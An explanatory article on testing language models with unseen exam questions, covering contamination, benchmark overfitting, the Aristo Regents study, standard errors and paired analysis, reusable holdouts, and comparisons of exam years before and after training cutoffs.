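# Testing language models on unseen exam questions: new test years, question variants and held-out sets

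## What a score on a fixed exam can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence systems. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models (programs that learn from large collections of text to predict what comes next) are exams, from school science papers to medical licensing questions. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments use them as a guide to what the model can do.

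A model may score 90% on a published exam because it learned the subject, because its training text included the questions and their answers, or because its developers prepared it for that type of exam. A score on the original questions does not distinguish these cases, so evaluators look for questions the model has not seen, such as those from later exam years, new tests written to match old ones, altered versions of known questions, and private exams. They report the differences in percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 80% is a drop of 10 points.

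An early and well-documented case is Aristo, a question-answering system that the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle began building in 2014. Its best-known target was the New York Regents science exam, which the state sets for pupils in Grades 4, 8 and 12. In 2016, the best AI system scored 59.3% on a Grade 8 science exam. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo scored 91.6% on the Grade 8 multiple-choice questions without diagrams. Clark and colleagues then checked this score in several ways that evaluators still use.

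### How evaluators give an exam to a model

An evaluator turns each question into a prompt, the text given to the model, and then turns the model's output into a mark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes one procedure for its exam, MMLU. The prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a given subject. It then gives up to five solved examples, the new question with its options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the evaluator takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice, so the model doesn't need to write anything.

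Most current evaluations let the model write out its working before it answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, instructs the model to end with a line of the form "Answer: A", according to its published methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A program searches the output for that pattern and, if it finds nothing, tries a list of fallbacks in order, such as the phrase "answer is B" or a lone letter at the very end. Other evaluators use a second language model to extract the answer. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a small model reads each response and returns a letter. The extracted answer earns a point if it matches the key.

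All of these steps can change a model's score without changing the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, once on the 1,319 test questions of the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K and marked the same outputs under three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.37%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, often picked up intermediate arithmetic and gave 54.59%. Verma also scored a larger model on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Three gave scores of 75% to 77%. The fourth used the letter probabilities at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put the answer, and gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing.

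Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, found that a strict marking rule can lower a model's score. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs because it often failed to put its answers in the required form. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 55% in Epoch AI's run of the same test, against a published figure of 65%. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but could not identify how, because those who publish scores often leave out the prompt they used.

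A competent evaluator would notice a score below chance and look for the fault. A discrepancy of three or four points is easier to miss, and many of the effects researchers hope to detect with new questions are about that size. Comparisons between old and new questions must therefore use the same prompt, answer-extraction rule and marking, or the difference in scores will also reflect the change in procedure.

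### The common tests

Six benchmarks recur throughout the research on this subject:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- GPQA has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which its authors intended to be hard to answer even with a web search. Its "Diamond" subset keeps the 198 that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.
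- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems with a number as the answer.
- MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Evaluators often use a subset of 500, known as MATH-500.
- MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

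The source of the questions matters as much as their subject. Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Much of the material was therefore on the web before the benchmark existed. The AIME, by contrast, has a new paper each year. Models also now score much higher on the older tests. GPT-3, the largest model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried in 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU, while *GIM* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored above 86% by 2023 and later systems around 90%.

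### From the questions asked to the questions not asked

A score is a model's average accuracy on the questions in one exam. Most readers want to know how accurate the model would be over all the questions of that kind that the setters could have asked. In statistical terms, the exam is a sample, the larger collection is the population, and inferring from one to the other is generalization. The score is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy over the population if the setters drew their questions at random from it and nothing about the model depends on which questions they drew. The error in that estimate shrinks as the exam gets longer.

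A score on a fixed exam is a reliable guide to how a model would do on other questions only if the exam's questions are representative of them and were not used to develop the model. The first condition rarely holds. Exam setters choose questions to cover a syllabus and to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and MMLU consists of questions that were freely available. To meet the second condition, evaluators insist on held-out questions, which developers use neither to train a model nor to make choices while developing it. If a model does well on a question only because that question was used in its development, the result doesn't show how it would do on others.

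How well a system generalizes also depends on the population considered. For the Regents exam, the narrowest is next year's paper, which has the same syllabus and format and probably similar phrasing. A wider population includes any Grade 8 science question, even those that require a drawing or a paragraph. A still wider one includes uses of Grade 8 science outside exams. A system could generalize almost perfectly to next year's paper but badly to uses outside exams.

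A child who can pick the right answer about melting iron can usually also explain it, and teachers rely on that link. Nobody has established the same link for machines in general. Clark and colleagues raise this concern about their own system. "Exams are designed with human reasoning in mind", they write, and a computer that reaches the answers by another route may lack the skills the exam is supposed to measure.

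### Rival explanations of a high score

Ability here means accuracy that carries over to new questions from the population of interest. A score can also have five other explanations, and several of them can apply at once.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without intent, because developers gather training text in bulk from the web, which includes exam papers, answer keys and forum discussions of both. A contaminated model can choose the right option without being able to solve the problem, and its advantage should disappear on questions that were unpublished when training ended. Evaluators therefore pay close attention to the training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, no text entered the model's training data.

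In benchmark-targeted training, developers train a model on material made to resemble a known test, such as thousands of new word problems in the style of GSM8K, but not on the test questions themselves. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since pupils who work through practice papers get better at the exam partly by learning the subject. However, the improvement may carry over fully to next year's exam and hardly at all to the same subject in another form, so testing on a new exam year will not expose this kind of training.

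Adaptive overfitting occurs when developers repeatedly choose models or settings by their results on the same test, which inflates the score. It can happen even if no test question enters the training data. If a team tries a hundred versions of a model and keeps the one with the best result, part of that version's lead will come from luck with those particular questions and won't carry over to new ones. How much this happens in practice has to be measured. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and found that older ones tend to separate the top models less well. They see repeated optimization against a fixed target as a likely reason, but acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause. Real progress on old problems would produce a similar pattern.

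A model can also score well by using shortcuts, which are features of a question that point to the right answer without the knowledge the question was written to test. In multiple-choice exams, these are often in the distractors, the wrong answer options. For example, paid crowd workers who write questions in bulk may use stock words such as "not" in wrong options, and a model can learn to avoid options with that word. Like targeted training, a shortcut still helps on new questions as long as the same authors write them with the same habits.

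Part of a multiple-choice score can come from guessing. A model that knows two thirds of the answers to a four-option exam and guesses the rest will score about 75%. On a short exam, a model may also score well because the questions happen to cover what it knows.

Researchers usually report the robustness gap, which is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the new or altered ones. A large gap on fresh questions of equal difficulty is evidence of contamination or adaptive overfitting. A gap near zero is evidence against both, but it does not rule out shortcuts or targeted training. Testing for those requires changing the questions themselves.

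### How the Aristo team tested its own result

Aristo combined eight solvers, each of which chose an answer independently. Some of the older ones searched a collection of texts for sentences that matched the question and an answer option. By 2019, two solvers built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa contributed most to the result. The team had trained these two on a general reading-comprehension test and then on science questions, including past Regents exams, and gave them retrieved sentences alongside each question. The team openly reported the use of past exams, but how well this training carried over to new questions still had to be tested.

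As a first safeguard, the team assigned each Regents exam whole to one of three sets: training, development (choosing between versions of the system) or the final test. For Grade 8, these sets held 125, 25 and 119 questions. Dividing by exam kept together questions that share a scenario or give hints about one another, whereas dividing the questions at random would have scattered them across the sets. The score of 91.6% therefore means 109 right answers out of 119, on exams from which the solvers had seen no questions in their science training. With 119 questions the standard error is about 2.5 points, so chance in the selection of questions could easily explain the difference between 90% and 93%, but not a score more than 30 points above the 2016 result.

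Aristo's test set was hidden from its solvers, but the team had tracked its progress on that set over several years and many designs, which can cause adaptive overfitting. To check for this, the researchers also ran Aristo on the Regents exams of 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project started and were in none of its datasets. Aristo averaged 92.8% for Grade 4 and 93.3% for Grade 8. Scores this high on new exams rule out any sizeable overfitting to the old test questions.

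Aristo's scores on the 2017 and 2018 New York exams are weaker evidence against contamination, because the exams were new to the project but not necessarily to its language models. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and New York posts its past exams online, so some of the questions could have been in RoBERTa's training text or in the texts that Aristo searched. Clark and colleagues report no check of the training text for exam questions. Later studies of exam years are stricter and compare each question's publication date with the model's training cutoff.

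To look for shortcuts, the team trained a new version of the RoBERTa solver on the answer options alone, without the question or any retrieved text. It scored 38% across the test sets, where guessing would give 25%. The options therefore contain some clues to the answer, but far too few to explain a score above 90%. This check does not detect shortcuts that use the question. One of the sample questions is about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, and the right option is that they "move more rapidly". A system might choose that option through a loose association between melting, heat and speed. One of Aristo's older solvers only measured such associations.

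For the third check, the team doubled the number of options from four to eight, trying out many wrong answers and keeping those that fooled Aristo, and then retrained the system on the new version. Scores fell by about 10 points on average. Guessing explains a little of the drop, because a blind guess now succeeds one time in eight instead of one in four. But a system that knew 89% of the answers and guessed the rest would fall only from about 92% to 90%. Most of the drop must have another cause, most likely that some of the earlier right answers had depended on weak distractors. The result does rule out that Aristo's success depended entirely on easy options. But because Aristo was retrained on the harder format, the 10-point drop does not show how far the original system's scores would have fallen. Later experiments on answer options test models without that retraining.

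The team also gave Aristo small tests of single skills, without training it on them. It scored 94% on questions containing "not". On pairs of questions where reversing one word should reverse the answer, it got both right 67.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. It scored only 6% on keeping count of the objects a person is holding, largely because it kept choosing "three". Any Grade 8 pupil can do this, so no Grade 8 exam includes it. Clark and colleagues credit the computer scientist Ernest Davis with the point that exams written for people leave out what people find easy.

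The team also examined 30 of Aristo's ordinary mistakes by hand. In 17 of them, the retrieved sentences contained no support for the right answer, and in another 8 the question described a situation that Aristo had to reason about for itself. Aristo made only 4 of the mistakes despite having good evidence for the right answer. It seems to have been good at using a relevant text once it had one, which is a narrower ability than knowing science.

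The 91.6% covers only part of the exam, because Clark and colleagues left out every question that had a diagram or required a written answer. In Grade 8, the multiple-choice questions without diagrams make up roughly a quarter of the total. Another quarter are multiple-choice with a diagram, and the remaining half require written answers, nearly all of them about a diagram. New York counts an overall score above 85%, including laboratory work, as meeting its standards "with distinction". Clark and colleagues compare their result with that standard loosely and only for the questions they kept, so the "A" in their title applies to about a quarter of the questions.

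Current models have largely saturated tests of this kind, meaning the best models score too close together near the top for the tests to distinguish them. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of their 60 benchmarks, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped even the graduate-level GPQA Diamond from its main index for that reason.

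## Statistical theory: chance, selection and repeated use of one test

A model's score can fall by several points from one exam to the next by chance, even if the two exams are equally hard and the model has seen neither. Before evaluators blame a gap on contamination, they need to know how large a gap chance alone would produce and how much a score rises when developers pick the best of many versions of a model.

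### The standard error of an exam score

Suppose a model would answer a share p of all the questions in a population correctly, and an exam is a random sample of n of them. Each answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average mark is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above this average and a wrong answer lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and p:

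standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators do not know p, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 90% on a 30-question exam, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30), or about 5.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 79% to 101%. The upper limit exceeds 100% because the method is only approximate for short exams with high scores.

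The difference between two exam scores is more uncertain than either score alone, because chance affects both and their variances add. For two 30-question exams at about 90%, the standard error of the difference is √(5.5² + 5.5²), or about 7.7 points. A model could get 27 questions right one year and 23 the next, a fall of 13 points, without any change in its ability.

Halving the standard error of an exam score takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that an evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This assumes that both models take the same exam and that their results on individual questions are partly correlated. For one model on two separate exams, with scores near 90%, the same calculation gives about 1,570 questions per exam, while the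 AIME has 30 questions a year.

*evalci* (2026) notes that many published scores have no standard error, and the standard errors that are published are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. One common cause is treating related answers as independent.

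### Four answers to one question are not four questions

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators often ask each question several times and average the results. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) averaged the results of four answers to each of 130 problems from recent mathematics competitions, and reported GPT-5's accuracy as 91.25%, plus or minus 2.4 points.

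Their interval follows from the formula above with n = 520, the total number of answers. The standard error is then 1.24 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of plus or minus 2.4 points. However, the four answers to each problem share its difficulty. If GPT-5 either always solved a given problem or always failed it, the three extra answers would add no information. The right n would then be 130, the number of problems, and the margin would be plus or minus 4.9 points.

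Most models fall between these extremes. Miller splits the variance of a single mark into a part that comes from which questions are on the exam and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. With K answers per question, the variance of the score is

(question variance + answer variance/K)/n

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the answer variance, not the question variance. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, which makes the answer variance twice the question variance. Four answers per question then halve the total variance, so 130 questions with four answers each give as precise an estimate as 260 questions with one answer each. Even with unlimited answers per question, the 130 questions would match only 390 questions with one answer each.

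The margin for GPT-5's accuracy on other competition problems of this kind should therefore be between 2.4 and 4.9 points. If only these 130 problems matter, the variance between questions does not count, and a margin of 2.4 points is, if anything, too wide. Balunovic and colleagues also drew 100 answers per problem from several models and computed 25 scores for each model, each based on four answers per problem. These scores varied little, but because the problems stayed the same, the variation reflected only the randomness in the answers. To estimate accuracy on other problems, an evaluator should first average the marks for each problem and then compute the standard error from the 130 averages.

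Questions can also be related. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this with real model results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Similarly, if an evaluator writes ten paraphrases of each of 100 questions, the 1,000 results contain much less information than results from 1,000 separate questions would.

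### Why variants should be analysed in pairs

A relation between questions can also be useful. When an evaluator alters existing questions, each new question has a partner, and the comparison can be made within each pair. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then an altered version of each, with these results:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 68 | 12 |
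| Original wrong | 3 | 17 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. Treating the two sets as separate exams gives a standard error of 6.0 points for the difference. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −3 to 21 points, which includes zero.

But the 85 questions with the same result in both versions add nothing to the difference. In a paired analysis, the evaluator scores each question +1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is 0.09 and their variance is 0.15 − 0.09², or about 0.142. Dividing the variance by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.8 points. The interval now runs from about 2 to 16 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

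McNemar's test gives the same conclusion using only the 15 questions whose results changed. If the alteration made no difference on average, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Fifteen tosses split 12 to 3 or more unevenly only about 3.5% of the time.

Pairing helps because a question that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. It helps for the same reason when two models take the same exam. One model's scores on two exam years cannot be paired, because the 2025 questions have no counterparts among the 2024 questions. Detecting a drop of the same size therefore takes far more questions when comparing exam years than when comparing variants.

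### "No significant difference" and equivalence

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce one as large. Finding no significant difference between old and new questions does not show that the model does equally well on both, because short exams will nearly always give that result. If a model scores 90% on each of two 30-question exams, the observed difference is zero, but the 95% interval for the difference extends 15 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with a large contamination effect.

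To show that two scores are practically equal, evaluators use an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, they set a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter, say 3 points. Otherwise they could choose a margin that fits the result. They claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. By convention they use the 90% interval, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one for each direction.

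Suppose a model loses three questions out of 100 when they are altered and gains three others. The difference in accuracy is zero, the paired standard error is 2.4 points and the 90% interval is plus or minus 4 points. This shows equivalence within 5 points but not within 3.

Very high scores can also hide memorization, a problem known as a ceiling effect. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a fifth of an exam. If it could solve 50% of the questions without memorization, its score rises by 10 points, because it would have missed half of the memorized questions. The rise is only 0.4 points if it could already solve 98%. When scores are this high, a small difference between scores on old and new questions is no evidence that the model had not seen the old ones.

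The standard error formula also fails for a perfect score, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. A model with a true accuracy of 90.5% would still get all 30 questions right about one time in 20. In 2025, Balunovic and colleagues expected that mathematics competitions whose questions have a single final answer might stop being useful for this reason as early as 2026.

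### Choosing the best of many versions

The calculations so far assume one model and one score, but developers save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often test them all. If 100 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of each score is 3.3 points. If chance errors are independent across checkpoints, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, or about 78%, even though all the checkpoints are equally accurate. With ten checkpoints, the highest score would average about 75%.

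The size of the test matters more than the number of attempts. On a test with roughly 14,000 questions, such as MMLU, the best score among the same 100 checkpoints would be only about 1 point too high. The inflation is also smaller when the checkpoints are similar. Checkpoints from one training run get many of the same questions right and wrong, so chance largely moves their scores up or down together, and picking the highest score adds less error. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the inflation on the 198-question test falls from about 8 points to under 4. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes this as one reason why repeated testing does less damage than theory allows.

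The remedy is to score the chosen version once more on held-out questions, because that score doesn't include the luck that got it chosen.

### The worst case for repeated use

Choosing the best model from a fixed list adds fairly little error on a long test. Blum and Hardt (2015) give the standard bound in *The Ladder*. If developers fix k models before seeing any results on a test of n questions, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). With 100 models and 1,000 questions, all the scores are within 6.4 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. With 10,000 models, that margin grows only to 8.0 points.

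The guarantee fails if developers look at each score before they design the next model. The later models then depend on the test questions, even if nobody has seen them. In the worst case, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n), so a hundredfold increase in submissions makes the error ten times as large.

Blum and Hardt show how this can happen with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. On a test of yes-or-no questions with a secret answer key, the attacker submits many random answer sheets and discards those that score below half. Each remaining sheet agrees with the key slightly more often than chance. The attacker answers every question by majority vote among these sheets, and the small advantages add up. In a simulation with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score, the final sheet did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

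Honest researchers can make the same mistake in a single step. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example has 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no method's true accuracy can exceed 50%. The analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps those whose correlation has the same sign in the held-out data, and combines them into one predictor. This resembles ordinary good practice because the analyst checks every attribute on held-out data. With 500 attributes, the predictor scored over 63% on the held-out examples but no better than chance on fresh data.

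### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both failures occur because each reported score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that limits how much gets out. The analyst can use the training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program. For each model, the program compares accuracy on the two sets:

- If the two are close, within 4 points in the experiment, the program returns the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted much.
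- If they are further apart, the program returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
- When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold itself. The noise limits how much any single held-out example can affect the replies, so the analyst cannot tune a model to individual examples. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. The number of questions an analyst can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of the models overfit. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout, the false 63% disappeared. They used a less strict setting than their proof requires, so the result shows that the method can work in practice but does not confirm the formal guarantee.

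Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and addresses public rankings. It publishes a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise shows the participant the old best again. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a margin of 1 point allows at most about 100 improvements. From every other submission, the participant learns only that it was not clearly better. The random answer sheets in the attack therefore give the attacker almost no information.

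The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions. For a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises that bound by about 11%, while the bound for an ordinary leaderboard rises tenfold. A practical version sets the margin at one paired standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest and got nearly the same ranking as the organizers. Participants can weaken this protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts.

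### What happened in real competitions

The worst case assumes that participants exploit every score as fully as they can. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined what ordinary participants do, using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best predictive model. Kaggle splits each test set, normally at random, into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public scores throughout the contest, and the private scores decide the winner. Because both parts normally come from the same source, a public score well above the private one is a direct sign of adaptive overfitting. In most other comparisons of old and new questions, a change in difficulty could also explain a difference in scores.

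Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting from repeated use of a test set. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences between public and private scores were within 2 points and were about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps, but one had a non-random split and the other four had very small test sets, one with data from only seven people. The largest competition had over 35,000 submissions, and its public and private scores were almost identical.

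The evidence was more mixed among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be strongest. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, public scores were about 1 point too high. More submissions had unusually large gaps than chance would produce, although this may be partly because many teams used similar models that made the same errors. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting may have occurred but was small, and suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

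Blum and Hardt had already offered an explanation. A team that only checks whether its latest model is well above its previous best is in effect following the Ladder rule. The number of possible answers may also matter. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work by Feldman and colleagues, which found that overfitting through reuse is harder when each question has many possible answers. If so, a mathematics exam with numerical answers should be harder to overfit than a multiple-choice exam with four options.

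The Kaggle result applies only partly to language models. It suggests that selection alone is unlikely to have a large effect on a test as long as MMLU. It is much less reassuring for a 30-question mathematics exam or the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which are far below the suggested minimum. The study is also no evidence against contamination, because Kaggle keeps its answers secret, while the answers to most language-model benchmarks are on the web.

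### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, has since developed a broader account of why benchmarks work. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he has written a new book on the subject and considers benchmarks broken but repairable. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that the main scientific contribution of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their scores. Accuracy often changes between similar datasets, but the ranking usually stays the same.

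His evidence comes mostly from image recognition, where models kept much the same ranking on new datasets. For example, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Models' scores could plausibly fall together, leaving their order stable, if new questions are harder for every model by a similar amount or if all developers have overfitted to a similar degree. But the order is only reliable for models whose scores clearly differ. Roelofs and colleagues point out that when many teams have nearly equal scores, random noise alone can change their ranks considerably. For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues compared the models in pairs on the same problems and could only place GPT-5,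 which had the highest average, between first and fourth.

Hardt gives two reasons why the argument is weaker for language models. The first is that each language model has its own, mostly undisclosed, training text, whereas the ImageNet models all learned from the same training images. "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test", he writes. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before comparing them.

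The other reason is that developers now combine many tests into one ranking, which can make the order of the top models depend on which weaker models are included. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place over three tests. Model A beats model B on two tests and B beats A on the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weaker models join, taking the last two places on the first two tests but finishing between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth. A's average place becomes 2 and B's remains 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed.

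## Comparing exam years before and after a model's training cutoff

A model cannot have memorized an exam written after its training ended. Evaluators therefore compare a model's accuracy on papers from an annual exam set before and after its training cutoff. Lower accuracy on the later papers, called a post-cutoff drop, may be a sign of contamination. The comparison is a natural experiment because the researchers do not control what the model sees in training, but a known date separates the questions it could have seen from those it could not.

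The comparison depends on three assumptions:

- The reported cutoff is correct, and no later text entered training.
- The papers are equally difficult, or the evaluator can correct for the difference.
- The new questions have no older near-copies, such as a similar problem on a forum.

If text from after the cutoff entered training, or if near-copies of the new questions were already online, the drop in scores on later exams will underestimate how much the model benefited from having seen earlier questions. A change in exam difficulty can make the drop too small or too large.

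### Dated programming problems

In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest older problems on Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before that date and 1,378 from after it. A model's score on each problem was the share of test cases that its program passed.

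Later problems might simply be harder, so Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model that memorizes solutions should do better on problems with many copies online, but only if those copies existed before the cutoff. They estimated this effect separately for problems from before and after the cutoff, holding each problem's official difficulty rating constant.

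Before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count was associated with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program passed a test case. The odds are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, so this increase would raise a 50% pass rate to about 51%. After the cutoff, the association was zero. The effect is small, but harder problems after the cutoff would not by themselves explain why the association disappeared.

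The researchers also used 837 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people normally solve by writing a program. They asked the models for the final number without any code. GPT-4 got some of the older puzzles right but none of the 72 newer ones. Among the older puzzles, it did better on those with many copies on GitHub. These answers are hard to work out without a computer, so a correct one suggests that the model had memorized it.

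The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo were less clear, because its performance on Codeforces problems was only weakly associated with GitHub copies in both periods. In the conference presentation, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (2024), Roberts and colleagues required a significant difference between the associations before and after the cutoff to conclude that there was contamination, and they named only GPT-4 in their final conclusion. They also acknowledged that Codeforces had changed over time. For example, the median input length in the public test cases rose from 18 characters before the cutoff to 38 after it.

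Comparing results across programming languages is another way to check whether later tasks were harder. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java tasks from before its cutoff but only 32.8% of those from after it. In Scala, its success rate fell by about 14 points, to 21.6%. It stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, two languages with much less code online. If the later tasks were harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages. However, GPT-4o's scores in OCaml and Haskell were already low on tasks from before the cutoff, so they had less room to fall.

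### What a reported cutoff covers

Developers pre-train a language model on a very large collection of text, then post-train it on smaller and more selective material, which can include solved problems. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) argues that the reported cutoff usually describes only pre-training. For instance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. The theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad took place in July 2025, so Google could have used its problems in post-training without contradicting the reported cutoff.

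A model's training data can include material from after its stated cutoff. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged using a small amount of such data for GPT-4. An exam held after a model's release is therefore a safer test than one held between its cutoff and its release. The MathArena team usually tests models within hours or days of each competition and marks any model released after the competition.

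### Adjusting for difficulty with human results: AIME and HMMT

Balunovic and colleagues used MathArena to compare scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of two competitions, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The 2024 problems had been online long enough to enter the training data of many models. The researchers used human contestants' results to correct for differences in difficulty.

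Suppose a contestant needed 70% to be in the top 5% in 2024, but only 60% in 2025. A model that scored 60% in 2025 just reached the top 5%, so its expected score for 2024 is 70%. If it actually scored 85% in 2024, 10 points of the 25-point gap between the two years reflect the easier 2024 exam, and only the other 15 count as a sign of contamination.

After this adjustment, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include this less prominent contest.

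An excess of 10 to 20 points on a 30-question exam is weak evidence of contamination for any single model. For a model that solves about half of the problems, the standard error of the difference between two such exams can be as high as 13 points. Finding an excess in many models adds less evidence than it would if they had answered different problems. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, every model would appear contaminated. The evidence against QwQ-32B-Preview is stronger, because its excess was at least 20 points larger than that of most other models on the same problems.

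Using OpenAI's web research tool, Balunovic and colleagues found that similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT 2025 problem were already online. The first AIME problem, for example, comes down to finding the number bases b for which b + 7 divides 9b + 7, which someone had already asked on Quora. Most of the eight were easier problems that strong models would probably have solved anyway, and the researchers think the overlap had little effect on the results. Any effect would have raised the 2025 scores and made the contamination of AIME 2024 look smaller than it was.

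*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examined whether a model finished its reasoning on AIME problems as well as whether its answers were right. The model, which had a July 2024 cutoff, scored 58.5% on problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it correctly answered every new problem on which it finished. The study concludes that the new problems were harder and that the model had not relied on memorized answers. But this does not rule out memorization, because a model that has memorized a solution may also finish sooner. The AIME may also have become harder over the four decades that the comparison covers.

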